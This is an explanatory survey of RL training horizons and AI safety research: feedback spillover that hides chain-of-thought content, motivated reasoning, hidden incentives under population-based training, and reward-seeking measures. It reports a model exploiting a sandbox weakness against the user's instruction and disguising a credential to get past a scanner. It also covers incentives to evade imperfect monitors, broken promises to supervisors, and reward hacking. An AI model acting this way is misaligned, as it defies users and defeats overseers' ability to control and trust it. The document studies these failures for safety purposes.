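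Shah's point about rigged tasks still applies to those two settings, where the model could not do well by honest work. Drori and colleagues also note that their results do not contradict earlier research, which found that reasoning stays informative when a model needs to write it out to complete the task, because the model could do without the material that disappeared.

### Two routes from the answer to the reasoning

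Drori and colleagues trace the effect to two separate causes, which the policy gradient makes visible. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the output, and let $R$ be the task reward and $P$ the penalty, both of which depend on $y$. The probability of the whole response is the probability of the reasoning times the probability of the output given that reasoning. The gradient of the expected reward therefore has two terms:

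$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-P)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[(R-P)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

The first term adjusts the reasoning and the second adjusts the output. The penalty $P$ appears in both, although only the output can trigger it.

The first term causes what Drori and colleagues call conditional feedback spillover. A model writes its output after its reasoning and tends to repeat what it has just written. Suppose that in the terminal task, the output mentions the checking program 60 per cent of the time when the reasoning mentions it and 10 per cent of the time when the reasoning doesn't. The model gets the right answer in both cases, but each mention in the output lowers the reward by 0.5.

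| | Reasoning mentions the program | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1 | 1 |
| Average penalty on the output | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Credit for the reasoning | 0.7 | 0.95 |

Training therefore favours reasoning that leaves the program out. This is credit assignment at work, as with the flood-defence outline.

The second term causes parametric feedback spillover, which does not involve credit assignment. The same network writes the reasoning and the output, so an update meant for the output can also alter the reasoning. If $g$ is the second term and $\eta$ the size of the update, the reasoning's log-probability changes by approximately

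$$\eta\; g \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$$

This product is positive when the change that makes the output look better also makes that reasoning more likely. Korbak's example of a word that becomes less likely everywhere is one such case. The effect could occur even if the reasoning received no credit.

A horizon of one step would block neither route, because the reasoning and the output that follows it belong to the same step.

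### Directing the penalty and separating the models

Each cause has its own repair. Reward targeting removes the penalty from the first term and keeps everything else:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[(R-P)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

In the example, both kinds of reasoning now get a credit of 1, so the penalty no longer makes training favour one over the other. The task reward must still apply to the reasoning, because otherwise the model would get no credit for reasoning that leads to right answers. Reward targeting thus shortens the optimisation horizon for the penalty but not for the task reward.

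The other repair, which the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo originally proposed, uses one model for the reasoning and another for the output. Drori and colleagues call it "mind and face". The two models have separate weights, so an update to the face cannot alter the mind. On its own, this repair leaves the first route open, because the mind still gets credit when the face avoids a penalty. Reward targeting alone still has the reasoning and the output share weights.

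An early version of mind and face had mixed results in the July experiments. In 5 of 10 runs on the terminal task, the phrase "ground truth" appeared in the reasoning more often than it did in the ordinary penalty runs. In November, the researchers tested each repair alone and both together. The table shows the combined results.

| Setting | Reasoning | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal task | Spillover entirely gone | Still high |
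| Polynomial task | Most of the expanded derivatives back | Same as with the penalty alone |
| Questions with hints | Hint mentioned about as often as with no penalty | Close to 0 |

With the hints, each repair used alone also kept the reasoning informative but lowered the training reward. The reward combines credit for right answers with penalties, so a total near zero could mean either that the model stopped using the hint to answer, or that it answered correctly but was penalised because it kept mentioning the hint in its output.

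The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes the fixes as a Pareto improvement over ordinary training, meaning a gain in one respect with no loss in another. The November results support this for the terminal and polynomial tasks but not for the questions with hints. As a further fix, Korbak suggested giving the reasoning and the output separate vocabularies.

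All these models are small by 2026 standards, and Korbak's expectation about larger ones is still a prediction. Drori and colleagues ask developers to train their most capable models on tasks built to measure the effect, and to check whether existing safety training already causes it. They also want developers who cite readable reasoning as evidence of safety to explain what they did about spillover.

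### When the answer does not need the reasoning

Even with no penalty on the output, a reward for the right answer does not ensure that the reasoning leads to it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. They cut each chain of thought short at every token $k$, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability $p_k$ of its final answer with the probability $p_T$ after the full reasoning of $T$ tokens. The average difference is the causal importance of the reasoning:

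$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the model's final answer and anything else. If the model assigns its final answer a probability of 90 per cent at the first token and that probability never changes, every term is zero.

Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and 18 tasks ended with a value below 0.1. Yu and colleagues also deleted the answer from the reasoning and tested whether another model could recover it from the remaining text. This measure fell on 17 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points.

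Yu and colleagues think the model can solve many of these puzzles without reasoning. They trained it to answer directly and found that, on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, it did about as well or better. The policy gradient helps to explain why training would not repair the reasoning in such cases. If the expected reward is $\bar R$ whatever the model writes beforehand, the first term becomes

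$$\bar R\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big] = 0$$

because the probabilities of all possible chains of thought always add up to 1. Credit assignment then gives the reasoning no consistent direction, and it can drift with noise or with updates meant for the answer. On puzzles about rearranging matrices, for example, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Models trained on summed step scores also wrote plans without calculations, but those plans earned reward.

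Two remedies worked in these experiments: a small amount of supervised training on good reasoning before RL began, and adding the two measures to the reward. The second matched the accuracy of ordinary training and made the reasoning more important to the answer and easier to check. However, it scores the reasoning directly, which OpenAI had advised against when the score depends on how the reasoning looks. The causal measure seems less exposed to that problem than a second model's reading of the text, because it depends on what happens when the reasoning is cut short.

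### Reasoning towards the rewarded answer

A reward for the answer can also affect how a model argues for it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that starts from a desired conclusion and plays down the reasons against it. They trained Llama 3 8B on five tasks without rewarding the content of its reasoning. One task rewarded compliance with harmful requests. The other four rewarded a fixed preference for safe or risky options, or for immediate or delayed payoffs.

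In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses per prompt, and the researchers trained it towards the highest-scoring one and away from the lowest. After training, they gave it written principles that called for the opposite behaviour.

As training went on, the models followed the principles less on all five tasks, and a judge model rated more of their reasoning as motivated. In one case, the principles required choosing the greatest long-term benefit, but a model recommended the immediate payoff and wrote, "I may not even need it in a year". One researcher rated 50 examples by hand on the same five-point scale and came within one point of the judge on 46.

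The prompt in the main test made motivated reasoning easier by asking the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles. Without that request, the models obeyed the principles more often, but obedience still declined with training in most settings. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one model. Every training example rewarded the behaviour that the principles later forbade, and they do not know what would happen if only, say, 5 per cent did. The tasks also needed no written reasoning, which may matter here as it did for Yu and colleagues.

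*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) extends the finding to models whose rules came from earlier training rather than the prompt. When RL trained them to answer harmful requests, the models retained their rules but interpreted them so narrowly that the requests seemed allowed.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, offers an explanation based on incentives. An agent earns a reward for completing a mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Let $B$ be the reward for the mission, $p_1$ and $p_0$ the chances of success with and without breaking the rule, $d$ the chance of being caught and $C$ the penalty. Breaking the rule then pays if

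$$(p_1 - p_0)\,B > d\,C$$

Suppose completing the mission earns a reward of 1, breaking the rule raises the chance of success from 40 to 90 per cent, and the monitor catches a fifth of violations and deducts 2 for each. Breaking the rule then earns 0.9 − (0.2 × 2) = 0.5 on average, and keeping it earns 0.4. If the monitor caught more than a quarter of violations, keeping the rule would earn more. But Baum warns that further training can also make the agent better at escaping detection, and therefore less safe.

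The same figures show how training can unintentionally reinforce motivated reasoning. Reasoning that takes the rule seriously leads to an average reward of 0.4, while reasoning that excuses ignoring it leads to 0.5, so the policy gradient strengthens the excuse. Baum adds that separate alignment training may not be enough, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to respect the rules only during alignment training.

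The argument assumes that breaking the rule still earns more reward after penalties, and that training finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. The second assumption can fail, as it did in the loan experiment with the reversed penalty, where the agent never learned to collect the bonus for naming the nationality openly. Rewarding an action can also lead to motivated reasoning only if the reasoning influences the action. When it doesn't, as in many of Yu and colleagues' puzzles, an excuse earns no extra reward.

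Reward targeting would not remove this incentive. If the penalty for breaking the rule applied only to the action, the reasoning would be trained on the mission reward alone, which is 0.9 when it makes the excuse and 0.4 when it takes the rule seriously. Training would then put less pressure on the reasoning to look innocent, but more pressure on it to argue for the violation.

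## Learners trained on immediate reward that still act for later reward

MONA relies on an agent trained with a horizon of one also acting only for immediate reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that this can fail. They trained simple learners on immediate reward alone, then added an outer layer of training that copied the most successful ones. The learners often began to give up immediate reward for more reward later, even though the original training's reward and horizon had not changed.

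The paper is about auto-induced distributional shift, a change that a learner's own behaviour causes in the situations it encounters. A news site's recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning more about its users, but it can also do so by causing such a shift, for example by driving away users who are hard to predict. These shifts can also be good, as when an effective collision-warning system makes near-crashes rarer in its own data.

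Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if acting on it would raise the learner's score but training does not teach the learner to do so. A horizon of one should hide the incentive to shape later situations.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

The researchers built "unit tests", a software term for small checks of a single property, to find out which training methods keep this incentive hidden. One is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting (betraying the other), but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this test, the learner plays against its own previous action. At each step it cooperates or defects and receives the following reward.

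| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1, whichever action the learner takes then. The table below shows the case of a learner that has just cooperated.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
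| Defects every time | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Defects once, then cooperates | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

With a discount factor of $\gamma$, cooperating changes the credit for an action by $-0.5 + \gamma$, which is a gain only when $\gamma$ is above 0.5. A learner with $\gamma = 0$ should therefore defect every time, so it passes the test by defecting and fails if it mostly cooperates.

The policy is a single adjustable number that sets the probability of defecting, and the learner cannot observe its previous action. This task is simple enough to rule out that a learner ignores later reward only because it is too weak to find the strategy, which could happen in a more complicated task. The test is also easy to repeat, and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has published code that replicates parts of it.

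The other unit test uses prediction instead of reward. The learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero in the next round. Raising the prediction to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the next round's error. Over many rounds, this distorted prediction lowers the total expected error if that variance is above 0.25.

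The basic training methods passed. The policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE learned to defect when $\gamma$ was 0, and ordinary gradient descent learned to predict zero.

### Copying the best learners

Population-based training (PBT) trains many learners side by side. Every $T$ steps, an outer loop replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Between these rounds, an inner loop trains each learner, in this case using only immediate reward.

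With PBT, learners often failed both tests. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the game, and found that learners failed only when the population was large and the interval was short. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

It would be natural to blame the outer loop's longer view, but PBT scored each learner only on its reward at the last step of the interval, and learners failed even when the interval was a single step. The payoff table explains how this is possible. Let $p$ be the probability that a learner cooperates now and $q$ the probability that it cooperated last time. Its average reward is

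$$q - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The inner loop adjusts $p$, the probability of cooperating now, and takes $q$, the probability of having cooperated last time, as given, so it pushes $p$ down. The outer loop compares whole learners. If policies change slowly, a learner that usually cooperates now probably did so last time too, so $q$ is close to $p$ and the average reward becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which rises with $p$. A learner that cooperates 90 per cent of the time averages −0.05, while one that cooperates 10 per cent of the time averages −0.45. Selecting learners on a single step's score can therefore favour far-sighted behaviour, because the learner's past actions affect that score.

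Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one, A, switches to defecting. The example has no inner loop, and after each step the outer loop replaces the worst learner with a copy of the best.

| | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of the other three | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | B becomes a copy of A |
| Step 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | A becomes a copy of B |
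| Step 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | A or B becomes a copy of a cooperator |

The paper describes the first two steps and states that the cycle then repeats. But by its payoff table, both defectors are worse off than the cooperators at step 3, so the outer loop starts to remove them. Defecting spreads only while a defector can still benefit from earlier cooperation.

A longer optimisation horizon can also cause failure by itself. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to increase the sum of rewards over the last $T$ steps. Learners then showed far-sighted behaviour only when $T$ was greater than 1.

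### Q-learning without an outer loop

One algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes failed even without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates how much each action is worth and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With $\gamma = 0$, the version in this experiment averaged the immediate rewards that had followed each action. It chose an action at random 10 per cent of the time.

In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time. The cooperation persisted when some runs were extended from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, though this does not prove that it would last forever.

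The learner misjudged the two actions because it averaged their rewards across periods of mostly cooperating and periods of mostly defecting. In either kind of period, defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating. But most of the cooperative actions came from cooperative periods, when they earned 0, and many of the defections came from defecting periods, when they earned −0.5. Occasional random defections in a cooperative period earned 0.5 and raised the estimate for defecting until the learner switched. A series of defections at −0.5 then lowered that estimate, and the learner went back to cooperating. Both estimates stayed near −0.07, whereas in the runs that passed they settled at about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

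REINFORCE avoids this mistake because each update uses actions from the current policy, whose choices do not depend on its previous action.

The Q-learning result depends on how the learners were initialised. Krueger and colleagues started each learner as if it had just cooperated and gave it an artificial memory of a defection that earned −0.5. Learners without this kind of initialisation always learned to defect. The experiment shows that $\gamma = 0$ does not guarantee myopic behaviour under every algorithm, but it is weak evidence that such failures are common.

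### A recommender that changes its readers

The next test of PBT used a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user visits, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict the click.

The top article makes users more or less likely to return, depending on how much it interests them, and always increases their interest in its topic. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict.

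Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, and compared ordinary training with a version in which the outer loop copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. Copying made the predictions improve faster. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and increased the total change in interests. The user base typically shrank to a single type after a few hundred steps.

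A more accurate recommender might change its users more just because it is better at finding articles they like. The researchers therefore compared recommenders trained with and without copying at the same accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, those trained with copying had changed their users more, but at low accuracy they had changed them less. It seems that only fairly good recommenders could benefit from the incentive.

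The designers built the shift into the simulation, so it also occurred under ordinary training. The experiment measures how much the outer loop adds to the shift. The result held only when the mix of users started roughly even and could change faster than the users' interests. The paper describes the simulation as "an extremely crude representation of reality".

### Moving learners between environments

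Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates still loses 0.5 reward, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next learner to enter that copy.

Suppose one learner always cooperates and another always defects. If each stays in its own environment, the cooperator earns 0 per step and the defector earns −0.5, so an outer loop would copy the cooperator. If they swap places after every step, the cooperator always follows a defection and earns −1, while the defector always follows cooperation and earns 0.5, so the outer loop would copy the defector. When there are more learners than steps between the outer loop's comparisons, it compares scores before any learner returns to an environment it has influenced.

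In both unit tests, swapping reduced far-sighted behaviour almost to the level seen in training without an outer loop. It also prevented Q-learning from settling on cooperating most of the time. Swapping worked less well with ten learners and an interval of one step, when learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

In the news simulation, swapping did not noticeably reduce how much users changed when the outer loop was present, and without the outer loop it mainly made learning worse. The copies of the site start with the same users, but those users change differently in each copy, so a recommender that has adapted to one audience may make poor recommendations for the next. The method also assumes that the copies do not affect one another, which would be hard to arrange for a real site whose readers talk to each other.

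### Applying the test to language models

*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, written later by one of the paper's authors, suggests trying the prisoner's dilemma on language models. A researcher could explain the game in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. The researcher could instead fine-tune the model on the game with a horizon of one. If the model then learned to cooperate, the author would consider it probably dangerous and would not deploy it without further investigation.

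The post contains no results and says that the test was designed for learning algorithms, not finished models. A model might cooperate because it is imitating people who plan ahead, or it might recognise the game from its training data and hide what it would otherwise do. The Q-learning result suggests that the fine-tuning procedure itself might teach cooperation, so a researcher should run the same procedure on a policy with one adjustable number before attributing cooperation to the model.

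A capable model might also reach far-sighted behaviour by reasoning. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic thinking and gives the example of a button that earns 1 in the current episode but loses 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode may still refrain from pressing it if it believes that the agent in the previous episode reasoned exactly as it does. If it decides to press, it should expect that its predecessor also pressed and left it with a loss of 10.

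Myopic training would work against this reasoning, because pressing the button always adds 1 to the immediate reward. A commenter on the post expects policy-gradient training to favour defection for this reason, but thinks selecting whole policies, as population-based training does, could favour collusion.

### Outer loops in ordinary model development

Developers of language models often select among whole policies, even without population-based training. They save checkpoints (copies of the network at different points in training), compare them on complete tasks and keep the best. They also try several learning rates or reward weights and keep the setting with the highest final score. Either kind of selection can favour policies that act for later reward when training used a horizon of one.

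Suppose a developer trains the flood-report agent with MONA and compares two checkpoints by their report scores. The first checkpoint writes the easy outline in 10 per cent of episodes and the second in 30 per cent. A report based on an easy outline scores 1 and a report based on a thorough outline scores 0.5, so the checkpoints average 0.55 and 0.65. The developer keeps the second, although no training update rewarded an outline for the report's score.

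No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether such choices lengthen a language model's effective horizon. The 2020 results suggest that choosing once among a few checkpoints would have much less effect than PBT, which needed large populations and frequent copying. Krueger and colleagues also point out that PBT selects the networks' parameters directly and many times in one run. Choosing a final checkpoint selects parameters only once, and tuning a learning rate selects them only indirectly. The risk is greater if a developer repeatedly picks the best checkpoint and continues training from it, because small differences can then accumulate.

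A developer who tunes $\gamma$ or the length of a step for the highest measured return will also tend to end up with a longer horizon whenever a multi-step hack raises that return. In the MONA experiments with language models, Farquhar and colleagues chose settings that worked for both methods and did not tune them to optimise a specific quantity, so this selection for longer horizons was probably weak.

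Comparing checkpoints by step rewards instead of final scores would not avoid the problem if each checkpoint works through its own episodes, because an episode with an easy outline still earns more total reward than one with a thorough outline (1.2 versus 0.8). A developer could instead have every checkpoint write reports from the same set of outlines, and judge the outlines separately. As with context swapping, a checkpoint could then not raise its report reward by making its own outline easy. But this comparison doesn't measure how well a checkpoint's own steps fit together. For that, the developer needs a test of the finished work that the agent's intermediate outputs cannot influence, such as the held-out reference tests in the coding experiment.

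## Frontier agents trained on long tasks

The gaming in the coding and loan experiments took two steps, while the most capable agents of 2026 work through thousands of steps. Under ordinary RL, these agents have more chances to prepare an easy reward, and their overseers have more to check.

### How long the episodes are

Developers publish little about the length of their training episodes. For the largest developers, the best public indication is a remark by Rohin Shah, head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. In a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that nobody would do RL on year-long episodes, and that episodes might reach "a week or a month at most".

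Shah was guessing about future training. Podcast host Rob Wiblin's written summary includes the line "for now, we're running it over a week at most", which sounds like it describes current practice. The transcript doesn't support that reading, so the interview is weak evidence that anyone trained on week-long episodes in 2026.

Very long episodes are impractical because rewards take too long to arrive. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives the example of training an agent to maximise a company's profit over a year. The developer would have to wait a year for each reward. Even with week-long episodes, an agent could go through only 52 rounds of training a year, each building on the last. Running thousands of copies at once gives more data per round but doesn't shorten the wait.

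Developers can also lengthen the horizon by linking shorter tasks. *No Reset* (2026) trains agents on sequences of tasks, with earlier work kept in context, and gives actions in one task some credit for results in later ones. Agents trained with this credit scored higher on all three evaluations than those trained only on each task's own reward. The confidence intervals overlapped, and the paper treats the result as limited evidence. If the benefit is real, it comes with the flood-defence agent's incentive, because an agent can raise its later scores by leaving either good or misleading notes.

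### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described problems with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that the company's tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it.

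Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this model often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, the user had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, while the benchmark's instructions were to post them on a public GitHub page. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet) so that it could post there.

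In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its assigned problem. When a scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised the access credential to get past. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, as in a multi-step hack. Unlike the loan agent, which hid what it was doing, this model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner.

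OpenAI's account of these incidents doesn't establish that long training episodes teach long schemes. It gives run times of "hours, days, or even weeks", which are not the lengths of training episodes, and it doesn't compare the model with one trained on a shorter horizon.

Persistence at run time could produce the same failures by itself. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of finding a hole in its sandbox on each attempt gets out about 5 per cent of the time if it gives up after five attempts, and about 63 per cent of the time if it makes a hundred. This is true even if training never rewarded an early step for a later escape. Training may still have taught the agent to persist, and reward at the end of long episodes is one plausible way to teach it. Training with a horizon of one could also do so if the overseer approved of each new attempt.

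Forgetting is another possible cause. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. An agent that has forgotten a restriction may break it without any incentive to.

A developer could separate these causes by training two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same rewards, one with ordinary RL and one with MONA, and then running both for the same length of time on new tasks. If both copies broke out of their sandboxes equally often, credit from later rewards would be an unlikely explanation for the breakouts.

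OpenAI made four changes before restoring limited access:

- It built new tests from the incidents. Improvement on these tests carried over to safer behaviour in use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and the model then stayed aligned for longer.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect and control.

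OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged all those they missed to be low severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed.

### Reward-seeking over one training run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model's aims change during RL training. It uses checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

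They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model or a test program. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, because a model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering a grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well if it believes that its grader rewards good behaviour. The agent that learned to leave a hard heading out of its outline could have been acting out of habit or seeking reward.

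A reward-seeker and a model that aims to do what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks which stated that graders reward one way of writing a Python loop while users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that stated the reverse. They put these claims in the training data rather than the prompt, where the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

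A shorter account by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the resulting measure for a feature $f$:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

In both terms, the other party's incentive is the opposite of the grader's. If the first copy uses the feature in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

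On average across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as RL went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. RL therefore made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

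| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the higher rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. This honesty is fragile, since it might disappear if the model came to believe that nobody was grading it.

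The measure's results also made sense for models whose behaviour was already known. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. This version showed a gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less for a second, weaker reward hacker.

Højmark and colleagues compared checkpoints with different amounts of RL training but did not vary episode length, which limits what the study can show about horizon. The grader gap also does not distinguish a model that seeks reward for its current action from one that would give up reward now to get more later. The results concern unreleased checkpoints from one run, and newer models may be harder to measure. In one transcript, for example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

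### Why a trait spreads

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a general way to study such changes. Their mathematical framework, trait selection decomposition, measures which training pressures make a trait more common. It is meant to help developers find and remove the pressure responsible for a bad trait instead of only suppressing the symptoms. The researchers checked the framework on several RL pipelines.

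The idea resembles natural selection, and a simple equation from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes it concrete. Let $p$ be the share of episodes that show a trait and $\bar A$ their average advantage under GRPO. Each batch of training then raises the trait's log-weight, which determines how likely the model is to show it, by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \; p \, \bar A$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. A trait therefore spreads quickly only if it is both common enough to be reinforced often and better rewarded than the alternatives.

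Now let $g$ be the difference in average advantage between episodes with the trait and episodes without it. Advantages average zero, so they must be $(1-p)g$ with the trait and $-pg$ without it. Subtracting one log-weight change from the other gives the change in the trait's log-odds, $L = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\Delta L = 2\,\kappa\eta\; g\; p\,(1-p)$$

We can apply this to the trait "writes easy outlines" in the flood-defence example. Suppose 10 per cent of the agent's outlines are easy, $\kappa\eta$ is 1, and GRPO divides differences in credit by a standard deviation of 0.5. We use the credits worked out earlier, with $\gamma = 1$ for ordinary RL.

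| Training | Credit for easy outline | Credit for thorough outline | $g$ | Change in log-odds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.144 |
| Myopic optimisation | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.036 |
| MONA | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 | −0.216 |

Under ordinary RL, the share of easy outlines rises from 10 to about 11.4 per cent in the first batch, then grows faster. Shortening the horizon changes the sign of $g$, so the same equation predicts that the trait will die out.

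How quickly easy outlines become the majority depends heavily on their starting share. With these numbers, they take about 9 batches if they start at 10 per cent, about 70 if they start at 1 per cent and more than 600 if they start at 0.1 per cent. This fits the early versions of MONA's coding experiment, in which the model tried the hack so rarely that even ordinary RL taught it honest behaviour.

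The *Beam Model Technical Report* compared predicted and actual changes across 318 training runs. It found that a behaviour's frequency before RL and its advantage under the reward together predicted the outcome better than the frequency alone.

This equation treats each trait separately, but a network's traits are linked, so rewarding one can strengthen another. Biologists have the same problem, since selecting animals for size may also change their temperament. They use Lande's equation, $\Delta\bar z = G\beta$, where $\beta$ is the selection on each trait and $G$ describes how the traits vary together. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) derives a similar relation for RL. Calculated before training, it correctly predicted whether responses would become longer or shorter in all three settings tested.

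*Physics of RL* offers a related model that may explain the o3 results, using a toy calculation to argue that more varied training favours reward-seeking. Writing easy outlines helps only where the agent is graded against its own outline. If that is true in one environment out of ten, with $g = 0.8$ there and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.08. Working out what the grader wants might help a little everywhere, say with $g = 0.3$. If both habits were equally common, the general one would spread almost four times as fast.

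### Whether longer episodes teach longer-term goals

An agent that pursues reward only until the end of an episode poses limited danger if the episode lasts five minutes. People who worry about AI systems seizing power usually have in mind systems with goals that extend much further into the future. Whether training on long episodes produces such goals is disputed.

Carlsmith starts from the premise that training can directly reward only consequences within an episode. In a month-long episode, updates depend on an action's consequences up to a month later, so training punishes a model for ignoring them, but no update depends on anything after that. A model that gives up reward within the month for something years away will score worse, so training will discourage that choice. The same argument applies to a five-minute episode.

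He nevertheless thinks that long episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. A model trained on long episodes gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, and it could use these skills to pursue a long-term goal. He also has what he calls a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about what happens over a month is more likely to also care about the indefinite future.

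In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shah says that a model trained on week-long episodes will by default learn to seize whatever gives it a high score after a week. He sees no strong reason to expect it to develop the much longer-term goal that taking over the world would serve. He accepts that deception learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones and that no argument rules this out.

The two agree that training doesn't directly reward goals beyond the episode and that such goals could arise anyway, but they differ on how much weight to give that possibility. Krueger and colleagues found that repeatedly copying the best-scoring models can favour effects that individual updates ignore, so the first point of agreement may be too optimistic.

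Shah's default is not especially reassuring for very long episodes, because they leave time for more plans to take control of the reward process. Carlsmith points out that a model that only wants reward within a month would still have a reason to help with such a plan if it brought the model reward before the month ended.

To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model on similar tasks with episodes of an hour, a day and a week, then offer each copy a choice between a small gain before the episode ends and a larger one afterwards. If Shah is right, the week-trained copy should wait up to a week for the larger gain, but no longer. On Carlsmith's view, some copies would wait longer than their training episodes lasted, more often after training on longer episodes. Since he expects only a modest effect, a null result from a small experiment would not refute him.

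High reward during training cannot show whether an agent wants reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training would favour several other motivations equally, so researchers have to look at cases where the motivations lead to different choices. They would also need to prevent the model from recognising the test. Højmark and colleagues' method could help here, using invented documents about when the grader gives its score.

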